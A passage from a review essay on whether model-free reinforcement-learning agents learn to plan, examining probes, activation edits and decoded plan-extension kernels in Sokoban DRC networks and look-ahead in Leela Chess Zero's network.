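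More computation might have helped only because it led the agent to explore better. This was tested by training a second agent only on the experience of a first. The largest improvement came when the second agent used five repetitions, even though the first had used one and earned little reward. The first agent had already gathered useful experience, but the network with one repetition could not turn it into a good policy.

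These results weaken the claim that this kind of skill requires a map-like layout. Architecture still matters, because most of the benefit disappeared when Ghugare and colleagues repeated a ResNet block instead of the gated one. The results are also consistent with the flat LSTM's poor performance in Sokoban, where the board was larger, mistakes were permanent and the network got a compressed view. A reasonable reading is that gated repetition helps in many puzzles and that a map-like layout helps further when the puzzle is a large grid.

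*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on Sokoban with a transformer, in which any square can exchange information directly with any other. The agent applies one block repeatedly and stops when its action probabilities barely change from one pass to the next. It solved roughly twice as many levels as a non-repeating transformer with 16 times as many parameters. In the episodes it won, it used more passes when more pushes remained. On 20 robotic control tasks the two designs did equally well on average, so repetition helped mainly where the task required many steps of foresight. Each pass includes a small convolution, so the architecture retains some preference for local patterns.

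### Planning or learned heuristics

Behaviour that looks like planning does not prove that an agent plans. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) trained small model-free recurrent networks to forage for food, and found that they returned to earlier food patches and explored where they were uncertain. Researchers usually associate such behaviour with model-based agents, and simple performance scores had not revealed it. But psychologists found that this association can mislead, even in a task designed to tell model-free and model-based learners apart.

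In this "two-step" task, each first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and the learner may then receive a reward there. If a rare transition leads to a reward, a simple model-free learner repeats its first choice because it was rewarded, while a learner with a model switches because the other choice usually leads to that place. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that model-free strategies can nonetheless "masquerade as being model-based". For instance, a learner could acquire the habit "after a reward in the left-hand place, make the first choice that usually leads left" without ever predicting anything.

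Ghugare and colleagues prove a more general result. For some tasks, a policy with too little computation can match the best policy on every training task yet fail on infinitely many longer ones. The proof uses the fact that a finite list of training tasks fits in a lookup table. Good training scores are therefore weak evidence of how a policy works. Testing on longer tasks can show that a policy relies on a lookup table, but passing those tests doesn't establish that it plans. In Lights Out, the order of presses doesn't matter and pressing a switch twice cancels out, so a network could find the right presses by solving linear equations. It would need to encode which presses flip which switches, which is a transition model of a sort, but it wouldn't need to compare courses of action.

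The same difficulty affects all three of Guez and colleagues' tests. A Sokoban agent with the rule "don't leave a box at the mouth of a passage if another box is further in" would avoid the corridor trap without predicting the result of any push. A convolution would apply the rule everywhere on the board, so the rule would carry over to unseen levels and to levels with seven boxes, and an agent could learn it from a modest number of examples. Tracing where a passage leads takes many local steps, so the agent would also play better with extra thinking time, and might learn to pace to gain that time.

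Some details of the DRC's play count against a thorough search. Taufeeque and colleagues compared how long the agent needed to think on each level with the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm that expands the most promising positions first, and found little relation. In one medium level, thinking led the agent to a longer route with needless backtracking. In another level, it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target, which an agent that accurately predicted the outcome would have no reason to do. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that none of this rules out a search guided by different rules of thumb.

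## Evidence from probes and interventions

Bush and colleagues looked inside the network to tell whether it was planning or following a rule of thumb. They trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels. They then tested their three conditions for planning in order: they looked for a plan in the activations, examined how it formed, and changed it to see whether the agent would follow the changed version.

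### A map of future moves

The probes tested for two concepts at each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it ("agent approach direction") and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it ("box push direction"). Both concepts use the same five labels, and both depend on what the agent does later, so an experimenter can assign the labels only after the episode ends. Drawn as arrows on the board, the labels trace the routes that the agent and the boxes will take.

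Bush and colleagues used two probes: the 160-parameter probe that reads one square, and a 1,440-parameter probe that reads a 3 × 3 patch. They trained both on 3,000 episodes of the agent's play and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on the raw board.

Most squares have the label "never", and a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right while knowing nothing about the plan. They therefore scored the probes by F1. If P is the share of a probe's uses of a label that are correct, and R is the share of the squares with that label that it finds, then

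F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels, so "never" counts for only a fifth. On the raw board, the one-square probe for agent approach direction scored 0.90 on "never" and zero on up, down and left. The macro scores below are averages of the published scores for each label:

| Concept and probe | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
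| Agent approach, one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent approach, 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box push, one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box push, 3 × 3 patch | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Widening the probe doubles its score for predicting box pushes from the raw board but hardly changes its score from layer 2. The network evidently stores most of what it computes about a square's future in that square's column of memory, as Bush and colleagues had hypothesised.

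They also tested a rival hypothesis, that the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained much larger probes, with 10,240 parameters, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire memory. These probes did only somewhat better than probes on the raw board. The agent therefore seems to store its plan as a set of arrows on a map. This is what one would expect, since its memory is shaped like the board and has no natural place for a list of moves.

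### The control that is missing

The gap between 0.25 and 0.93 probably overstates what the agent learned. The raw probe sees the contents of a single square. The probe on the memory also reads one square, but repeated convolutions have by then carried information there from the rest of the board, and a ConvLSTM with random weights would do some of that carrying too. Bush and colleagues also trained raw-board probes on 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 patches, which corrects for part of the difference. They did not run an untrained-network control. (Their interventions do include "random probes", but those are random vectors added to the trained network, which is a different check.)

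The nearest substitute for a control is a series of snapshots of the agent, taken every million steps over the first 50 million. The probes' scores rose quickly in this period and a little more over the rest of training. These scores are hard to interpret because the labels for each snapshot come from that snapshot's own play. Early in training, the agent moves clumsily, so a low score may only mean that its movements are hard to predict.

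A fair control would have the trained agent play, feed the same boards to a network with random weights, and use a probe on that network to predict the trained agent's moves. That probe would very likely score far below 0.93, because correct box routes are a large part of the solution to a level. But we can only guess how much of the gap is due to learning until someone runs the experiment.

### How the plan forms

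Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded the map after each tick to see how plans develop. In all three layers, the map increasingly matched what the agent later did. This could show only that the agent was committing to a plan, whether or not the plan was getting better. But the agent also solves more levels when it has this extra time, so its plans probably improve as well.

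The pictures of individual plans show more about how the agent plans. In some levels a line of arrows grows from a box towards a target, in others it grows from a target back towards a box, and sometimes two such lines meet. Several routes can grow during the same tick because a convolution acts on every square at once, whereas standard search algorithms extend one position at a time. Bush and colleagues call this parallelised bidirectional search. They think Sokoban is unusually well suited to it because boxes and targets are obvious starting points.

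The second condition, that the network evaluates its routes, is harder to establish. In one level, the network first plans to push a box down a corridor to the closest target. Carrying out this plan would block the corridor, leaving the agent unable to get behind the box for the next push. Within a few ticks, a longer route replaces it. In another level, the network plans to send two boxes to the same target, then redirects the one that can go to another target. There are five examples of each pattern, all from handmade levels. They illustrate the claim well, but a count of how often the network repairs a bad route, and how often it fails to, would be much better evidence.

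When the experimenters removed the agent from the board, creating levels unlike any in training, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels the routes later disappeared. So it can form these routes without working forward from the agent's position.

When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network found another route in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network took it in only three of five. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. A planner that compared routes by length or value should have taken the shortcut every time, whereas a process that repairs broken routes and leaves working ones alone would behave as this network did. Such a process would also fit Taufeeque and colleagues' doubt that the DRC searches among rival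 plans, but ten examples are too few to settle the question.

A further experiment used the corridor trap, in which pushing the nearest box onto its target seals off another box. The experimenters varied the corridor's length and counted the thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels. It needed none for corridors of length 2, two for length 10 and three for length 14. Each extra step let the agent handle about four more squares of corridor, less than half of the nine that a signal can travel in one move. In the pictures for the longest corridors, the agent's planned path grows backwards from the far box. Once the path reaches the entrance, the plan for the nearest box changes and the agent pushes that box out of the way.

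The timing would also fit a heuristic that traced passages, but in the pictures the plan changes just when the traced path reaches the disputed square.

### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues edited this map to test whether the agent uses it. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. They reflected and rotated these levels to make 200 of each kind. Without edits to the map, the agent chooses the short route.

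At every step, the experimenters added the vector for "never" along the short way. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long way until the agent had taken it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long way, and they used random vectors as the control.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors (%) | Agent's route, random vectors (%) | Box's route, probe vectors (%) | Box's route, random vectors (%) |
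| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The interventions can therefore steer the agent over whole episodes. Random vectors do better than one might expect on the agent's route, though their results vary widely. In layer 3, the standard deviation across five sets of random vectors was 37.9, larger than the average, so at least one set must have worked well. Apparently, many kinds of disturbance along the short path can divert the agent from it. The layer 3 result for box routes is clearer, because random vectors almost never had the desired effect there.

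When the experimenters left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction vectors, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans its own path mainly by avoiding certain squares, and plans box routes more by extending them. A more skeptical reading of the table's first column is that "never" works rather like a wall, and that a detour around a wall takes little planning. The box results are harder to explain this way.

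I think the edits most relevant to evaluation were those in 200 further corridor levels. The trained agent solved none of these levels without thinking time and the vast majority with it. The experimenters then withheld thinking time and added a single direction vector at the target in the corridor's mouth, as though the agent already planned to walk in that way. The vector did not encode anything about the nearest box, but in many cases the agent now pushed that box aside and solved the level.

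This edit worked very well in layer 2. Adding a direction vector for the box itself did no better than a random vector in that layer, but in layer 3 the box edit was the more effective of the two. Bush and colleagues infer that the network checks the two kinds of route against each other at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. If so, it detects that one part of its plan would spoil another, which requires some prediction of what a push leads to. This is a more limited ability than comparing two complete plans and choosing the better one.

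In snapshots from early training, the more accurately a probe could read the map, the more extra medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. The correlation is strong, but almost everything about a network improves early in training, and any two improving quantities will correlate. A slightly more specific comparison shows that the agent gained more from the 15 extra ticks in snapshots where the map improved more during those ticks.

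None of this identifies the rule that produces the arrows. An arrow on a square predicts what the agent will do there and where the box will go under the agent's own policy. It doesn't predict what would happen with pushes the agent never considered. Finding a transition rule requires examining the weights, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later did.

### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on three other Sokoban networks and on a second game. They call the results preliminary, but these experiments come closest in the paper to testing the architecture's role.

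DRC(9,1) lacks the repeated ticks that might seem to encourage planning. After 100 million training steps, it solved 94.2 per cent of unseen levels, and thinking time raised its success on medium levels by 5.3 per cent. Probes detected the agent's route clearly only in layers 8 and 9, and the box routes in layers 6 to 8. Plans took more moves to form than in DRC(3,3). Edits steered the agent, though the experimenters had to make the vectors four times as strong. Box edits worked better in layer 6 than in layer 8, where the probes were more accurate. This is fairly good evidence that a plan can form without extra ticks.

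DRC(1,9), which has only one layer, solved 84.9 per cent of unseen levels. Probes found routes for both the agent and the box, and edits worked very well on the agent's route but less well on the box's. Its map also became more accurate over five thinking steps (45 ticks), but this extra time added only 0.8 per cent to its solve rate on medium levels. Evidently a more accurate map does not always lead to much better play, which somewhat weakens the argument from the snapshots of DRC(3,3).

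The ResNet, which has 24 blocks of two convolutions each, is the most interesting of the three because it has no memory. Probes for box routes improved up to about layer 10, and probes for the agent's route up to about layer 16, before both declined. The network seems to compute the boxes' routes first and then the agent's. In two of four example levels, it had a complete plan by layer 10.

Edits to the ResNet's activations were most successful in the first layer, even though the probes were less accurate there. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan early and then refines it, so an early change carries through. But a strong edit in the first layer might also distort the network's representation of the board, which every later layer depends on. The ResNet results are therefore good evidence that a network can represent its future moves without recurrence, but weaker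 evidence about how it produces that representation.

Like the original DRC, all three networks process the board by convolution and keep a column of activations for every square until near the output. The comparison shows that neither memory nor repeated ticks are necessary for the map, but it does not test whether the board-shaped layout is. That would require looking inside a network without that layout, such as Guez and colleagues' flat LSTM. Bush and colleagues expect that their square-by-square probes would fail on such networks and that an experimenter would have to probe a whole layer at once.

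The second game was a small version of Pac-Man, played on random 13 × 13 mazes by another agent with the same DRC(3,3) architecture. The agent eats food while ghosts chase it, and certain pills briefly let it eat the ghosts. The experimenters first probed for agent approach direction as defined in Sokoban and found little sign of it. After some experimentation, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. They needed a 3 × 3 probe to predict the direction too, so the network may spread that information over neighbouring squares, or may not represent direction exactly.

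This is the weakest of the additional results. The scores were relatively low, the experimenters chose the concept after others had failed, and they reported no interventions. The result still bears on whether emergent world models are surprising. The same architecture represented routes to the end of the episode in one game but only a short way ahead in the other, where moving ghosts make distant plans less useful. The task therefore seems to influence how far ahead a plan extends, though the architecture may determine where in the network it is located.

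Bush and colleagues describe the DRC as "a generic model-free agent", but acknowledge that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered". Their evidence that the DRC forms and uses plans is much stronger than any evidence about how unlikely it was to learn to do so.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a network of a quite different design. It normally guides a tree search in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They removed the search and examined the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass and still plays far better than most amateurs.

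Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. It uses attention instead of convolutions, so each square can take in information from any other square, with weights that the network computes for each board position. The layout is therefore map-like, but the network has no built-in preference for adjacent squares. It also doesn't run the same layer repeatedly.

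The design also builds in part of the geometry of chess before training, because each square's input includes a list of the squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move. The output is tied to the board too, since the network scores each move using only the final activations at the squares where the move starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network would store information about a future move at that move's squares, and they tested the guess there.

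"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" selects 22,500 puzzles from a set of 900,000, keeping those that Leela solved, that a much smaller network did not, and in which the opponent's reply was easy to foresee. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the first move is the one Leela must choose now and the third is Leela's next move.

Their main tool was activation patching. They altered one detail of the board so that the best move was no longer good, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the activations of one square from that run into a run on the original board. If the network then assigned a lower probability to the right move, that square's activations must have held information used to choose it. In layer 10, patching the destination square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability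 of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries this information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Deleting that connection, just one of about 1.5 million attention weights, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other components follow the moves of particular pieces (22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks). Blocking the relevant piece's components from carrying information out of the third move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles, while blocking those for other pieces had little effect.

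Finally, they trained a probe to predict the square where the third move would end, given the square where the first move ended. After layer 12, it was right 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe reached 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights, a control that the Sokoban work lacks. Uniform guessing among 64 squares would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time, so the puzzles, the input and the network's design account for some of the accuracy, but most of it comes from training.

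The puzzles are biased towards the result, since each has one clear line of play that Leela is known to find. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to take a sacrificed piece, and the effects are weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it considers more than one and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though both depend heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles it says the network has "forgotten" and argues that learned priors can override look-ahead, in which case a network may look ahead correctly and still play a different move.

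Leela is an imperfect example of a model-free agent, because its developers trained this version to imitate the results of tree searches that an earlier version ran using the rules of chess. Training a network to match those results in a single pass favors networks that develop some internal substitute for look-ahead. Leela's representation of the third move is still emergent in the narrow sense that nobody trained it to output that move. The training makes look-ahead less surprising than it would be from reward alone, but the architecture, which has no local filters or repeated layers, makes it somewhat more surprising than in a DRC.

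### A test with AI research agents

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes an experiment that bears on how obvious these findings are to someone who has the trained network but not the paper that reported them. Du and Chung's system, Station, lets six AI research agents choose their own questions, run experiments and read one another's results. They gave Station a trained model-free agent and a box-pushing game, switched off web access, and asked whether such agents form internal plans and how the plans guide behaviour. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

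Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts: four on probing, four on how plans form, and three on interventions. A part counted as recovered if a final report stated much the same finding and gave evidence for it. GPT-5.5 scored three reports from each of three runs, scoring each report three times. A human expert who did not know which system had written the reports largely agreed with GPT-5.5's scores.

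Station recovered 75.8 per cent of the 11 parts on average and did best on the probing results. Its research agents generally found concepts close to the original ones but had more trouble using them to steer the game-playing agent. They did not discover that plans grow in both directions. Two other research systems recovered between 6.1 and 19.2 per cent, partly because they started by probing for unsuitable concepts and never moved on from them.

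The result partly supports the probing work, since a new investigation reached much the same findings. The two are not fully independent, because Chung co-wrote both papers and the models were released in 2026, a year after Bush and colleagues published, so their training data may have included the earlier findings. However, the other systems used some of the same models and scored poorly, which suggests that recall alone does not explain the result.

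The experiment is a crude measure of surprise because the question already mentions internal plans, but the pattern of hits and misses is still suggestive. Investigators who thought to look square by square could find a map of future moves, though not everyone who tried found one. Station missed that plans grow from both boxes and targets, which value iteration would not have led anyone to predict. It may have missed this because the result was less expected, or only because Bush and colleagues found it by studying pictures of plans one at a time.

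## Transition rules read from the network's weights

Probes found a map of future moves in the DRC, and pictures of that map showed routes growing across it, but neither revealed the rule that makes a route grow. That rule has to be in the weights, which stay fixed after training while activations change with each moment and level. A rule found in the weights therefore applies wherever the network plays. Researchers call a group of weights that together carry out one computation a circuit.

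Reading the weights also makes it easier to separate what the architecture supplied from what training added. The architecture determines which activations a weight connects, and training adjusts the weight's value from a random start. If a filter moves activity one square to the right, the connection between neighbouring squares comes from the architecture, and the rightward direction comes from training.

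### Plans fifty steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also began by training probes. They used play from the hard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The two main concepts were the ones Bush and colleagues had used, but each probe took 192 numbers per square as input, drawn from all three layers. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 per cent and predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 score of 72.3 per cent.

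They then edited the activations at a single square to change the direction in which the agent would push a box. This worked in 49.3 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent when an edit counted as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. The agent seemed not to follow edits that would have left a box stuck against a wall, perhaps because it predicted the result or because the rest of the map still contradicted the edited square.

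The 2024 study also separated the part of the network that forms the plan from the part that reads it out. The original output layer contains about 0.8 million of the network's 1.29 million parameters and accepts only ten-by-ten boards. Taufeeque and colleagues left the recurrent weights unchanged but replaced this layer with a 135-parameter readout that applies the same probes at every square and pools the results. The new readout chose the right action 77.9 per cent of the time on medium levels and let the network play on boards of any size. The network solved 64 of the 484 levels larger than ten squares in both dimensions, and 221 of the 486 that fitted within the original size. The largest levels it solved had roughly three to four times the area and number of boxes of a training level.

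Any convolution will run on a larger board, so the architecture explains why the network could produce a plan there, but not why the plan was sometimes good enough to solve the level. For that, training must have produced a rule that doesn't depend on the size of the board.

The modified network still failed on some very simple levels. In one type, the agent has to push boxes along a corridor that zigzags across the board. The network solved these levels up to 15 × 15 but no larger ones, no matter how much thinking time it had. The probes could show that the plan was incomplete but not why.

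### Channels that store pushes

Taufeeque and colleagues answered that question in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by examining the same trained network without probes. DRC(3,3) has three layers of 32 channels each. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many of them each stored one direction of movement. They call these path channels. If a "box right" channel is highly active at a square, the agent will later push a box right from that square.

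| Group | Channels | What the channels mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares that the agent will leave in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Several directions of movement together |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move, at its own square or across the whole board |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
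| No label | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover ten to fifty steps ahead. This division is useful when two boxes must pass through the same square in different directions. A short-term channel stores the first push while a long-term channel stores the second. Once the first box has passed, the second push moves into a short-term channel.

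To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from the present contents of a square, with and without future moves. Adding future moves raised the average correlation from 0.21 to 0.66 for box-movement channels, but only from 0.71 to 0.77 for entity channels, so the entity channels mostly copy the input. Like the raw-board probes in the earlier study, the baseline probably makes the learned part look larger than it is, because it used the contents of only one square.

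Two experiments tested whether the network depends on these channels. In the first, the experimenters erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the board. Doing this to all the path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing it to the 37 other channels reduced the share by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

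The second experiment tested whether editing the channels directly could make the agent take a different action, using 10,000 moves. Edits to box-movement channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, slightly above the probe's best-case figure. Edits to agent-movement channels succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the corresponding probe. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves where it was.

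### How a route grows

The network starts a route from the picture of the board, with short pieces at both the box and the target. The encoder's two layers are linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply their weights by those of the next layer to get a single 9 × 9 filter from the picture to each path channel. These filters activate a few squares ahead of a box, in the channel's direction, and a few squares before a target.

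The pieces are then lengthened by other filters, which the paper calls plan extension kernels (a kernel is a convolution's filter). In a "box right" channel, a forward kernel copies activity from each square to the square on its right, and a backward kernel copies it to the square on its left. The other directions have similar kernels, and turn kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's. Turn kernels have smaller weights, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them.

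A row of six squares shows how this works. A box stands on square 1 and the target is square 6, so the agent has to push right from squares 1 to 5. Suppose the picture holds the "box right" channel at 1 on squares 1 and 5. The route has to grow across the three squares between them. Suppose also that each of these squares takes half the activity of its left neighbour, through the forward kernel, and half that of its right neighbour, through the backward kernel. (These weights are invented, and the real network passes the signals through gates.)

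| After update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The two pieces meet on square 3 at the second update and then strengthen each other. If the route grew only from the box, it would reach square 4 two updates later, with a strength of only 0.125.

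The example also shows why the network fails on long corridors. The leading edge of a route weakens with every square, so after ten squares its strength is about 0.001. In the real network, Taufeeque and colleagues saw a route on a 40 × 40 level fade out after 10 to 15 squares. To compensate, they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the recurrent state by 1.2. In the example, that would make the leading edge about six times stronger after ten squares. With this change, the real network could solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of a level with a misleading route, which it had previously solved only at 20 × 20.

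This repair is good evidence for the account, because the suspected cause of the failure came from reading the weights, and changing them largely fixed it. But scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the recurrent kernels, so the other channels must contribute something the account leaves out. With a larger factor of 1.4, activity on one 40 × 40 level became chaotic and the plan got stuck in a loop, although the paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that stabilises longer paths.

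### How routes stop, fail and compete

The encoder and the entity channels send negative signals to the path channels at targets, at walls and next to boxes. Without these signals, the extension kernels would continue a route through walls and past its target.

The same kernels can remove part of a route that turns out to be blocked. If square 4 in the example is a wall and the channel is held at −1 there, the backward kernel carries negative activity towards the box. Square 3 settles at about −0.33 and square 2 at about 0.33. The agent can still push the box from square 2 to square 3, but the plan no longer includes the impossible push into the wall, and a route that turns downward at square 2 competes with a weaker alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking.

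The researchers tested whether negative activations weaken the neighbouring part of the route by replacing them with positive ones of the same size, which should stop the weakening. This worked in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in short-term channels also have other functions, including choosing between directions.

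That choice depends on inhibition between the short-term channels for different directions. At each square, these channels suppress each other, so a small difference in strength grows until only one direction remains active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box, one starting down and the other right. Both channels were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both stayed active. The long-term channels do not compete in this way, so the network can keep plans for later.

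Two routes can exist at once and compete. This partly answers the doubt in the 2024 study, which had found no simultaneous plans and no mechanism for deciding between them. However, the strength of the routes' activations decides between them, and that is a poor measure of how much reward a route will bring.

In one case study, a level had two routes to the target, 7 and 13 squares long. The experimenters wrote both routes into the network's memory, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and then chose the longer one, because its last stretch was straight and arrived with more activity. When the longer route had three squares left to complete and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. It selected the route that connected first or most strongly, even though the longer route's six extra pushes reduce the reward by 0.6. In ordinary play,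 this is usually the shorter route, since shorter routes take fewer updates to complete.

The network therefore evaluates routes in the sense that it weakens blocked ones and keeps those that connect. It hasn't been shown to predict the return from each route and compare the two numbers. The 2024 study looked for such numbers with probes for the value estimate. Probes of a whole layer explained at least 97.7 per cent of the estimate's variance, but Taufeeque and colleagues thought they were probably counting the squares the agent would step on.

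### From a transition model to part of one

Taufeeque and colleagues made more cautious claims about this mechanism in their 2026 ICLR conference paper than in their 2025 preprint. In the preprint, they wrote that the extension kernels "constitute a transition model in the sense that they encode the dynamics of Sokoban". They also treated the path channels' activations as analogous to a value function and presented the agent as a mesa-optimizer with its own learned value function. In the abstract of the conference version, they claim only "part of a learned transition model" and a "planning-like algorithm", and don't mention a value function.

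The newer wording fits the evidence better. The preprint acknowledged that the supposed value function ignores the length of a plan, even though each step costs the agent reward. The kernels contain one fact that a transition model would need, that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. But they combine this fact with what the agent tends to do. Activity that spreads from square 2 to square 3 in the "box right" channel indicates both that the box will arrive at square 3 and that the agent will then push it right again. A full transition model would give the result of any push in any position, including pushes the agent would never make.

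More of Sokoban's rules appear elsewhere in the weights. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, and one kernel copies activity from a "box down" channel to an "agent down" channel one square higher. Agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which find a way for the agent to reach a box. The negative signals represent the rule that walls and boxes block movement. These rules are spread over many filters, and nobody has found a place where the network combines them into a complete representation of the next board.

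### What the design gave and training added

For each part of the mechanism, the architecture provided a connection or a place to store numbers, and training gave it a function.

| Part of the mechanism | Supplied by the design | Supplied by training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving a plan by one square | A 3 × 3 filter, identical at every square | Different weights for each direction |
| Storing a plan | 32 channels per square in each layer | Which channels stand for which direction and how far ahead |
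| Starting a route | A link from the picture to every layer | Starting points at boxes and targets |
| Stopping a route | Channels that can be negative | Negative signals at walls, targets and boxes |
| Choosing a route | Filters between all the channels of a layer | Inhibition between different directions |

The first row matters most for the transition model, and the design contributed a great deal there. A push moves a box one square, which is as far as a 3 × 3 filter reaches, so to represent "right", training mainly has to strengthen the weight for one of nine positions. Since the same filter applies everywhere, a push anywhere on any board helps to train it. Without shared weights, the network would have to learn the same shift separately for each square. It would have been more surprising if a competent DRC had not used its filters this way.

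The lower rows depend more on training. Before training, no channel represents any direction, and the design doesn't favour routes that grow from both ends or separate near plans from distant ones. The trained network makes little use of the cell state. Replacing it with its average value at the start of each move reduced performance by only 21.3 per cent, while doing the same to the layers' outputs, the hidden state, left the network unable to solve any level. The network therefore carries the plan from move to move mainly through the outputs. This agrees with Guez and colleagues' finding that a network without a cell state plays almost as well.

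Snapshots from training confirm that the network learned the inhibition between directions. For the first 10 million steps, the average weights between the short-term box channels were close to zero and showed no sign of inhibition. The full pattern was in place by 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, so it was evidently easy to learn. It only grew stronger after that.

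Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from different random weights. An automatic method labelled between 28 and 36 channels in each of them as carrying plans or next actions, compared with 38 in the original network. All five networks had forward and backward extension kernels, and most had clear inhibition between directions. The automatic labels are imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent for box and agent channels against hand-assigned labels on the original network.

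The kernels in these comparisons are averages over many individual filters, which makes the mechanism look tidier than it is. Most of the individual "box down" filters shown in the paper do not match the idealised pattern, although according to the main text, most of these differ from it only by a shift or by a square or two. The consistency across networks still makes it unlikely that the original network was a fluke, and suggests that the design, the game and the training method together made something like this mechanism probable. The comparisons don't show how much each factor contributed, because all five networks shared all three.

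The ResNet would be a natural comparison. In the 2024 study, a box-direction probe on it had an F1 score of 84.5 per cent and predicted about 80 per cent of moves 50 steps ahead, but nobody has published an equivalent analysis of its weights. Each of its layers has its own filters, so if it extended routes in the same way, it would have had to learn the shift separately in every layer that used it. Finding the same kernels there would suggest that training on this game tends to produce this solution even when the network can't reuse one set of weights.

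A recurrent convolutional design doesn't always lead to this solution. The maze experiment in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* started the line of research that led to the Sokoban work. At a junction, the maze network apparently passed on a negative mark only if all the passages leading there were negative. Like the Sokoban network, it spread negative marks back from places that lead nowhere, but it didn't seem to build routes outwards from their ends.

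### What nobody has decoded

Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label, and the known mechanism doesn't account for everything the agent does. The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, turns to another and comes back to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch. Slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent by one square can also make the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

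These gaps affect the transition model as well as the choice of plan. To interleave pushes of two boxes correctly, a planner must account for how moving the first box changes which squares are free for the second. The long-term channels can hold a push until an earlier one is finished, but the decoded circuit doesn't show how the network determines whether that push will still be possible by then. Bush and colleagues' corridor experiments suggest that the network sometimes does determine this. Tracing the weights responsible would show whether it predicts the changed board or relies on a learned rule about boxes that block passages.

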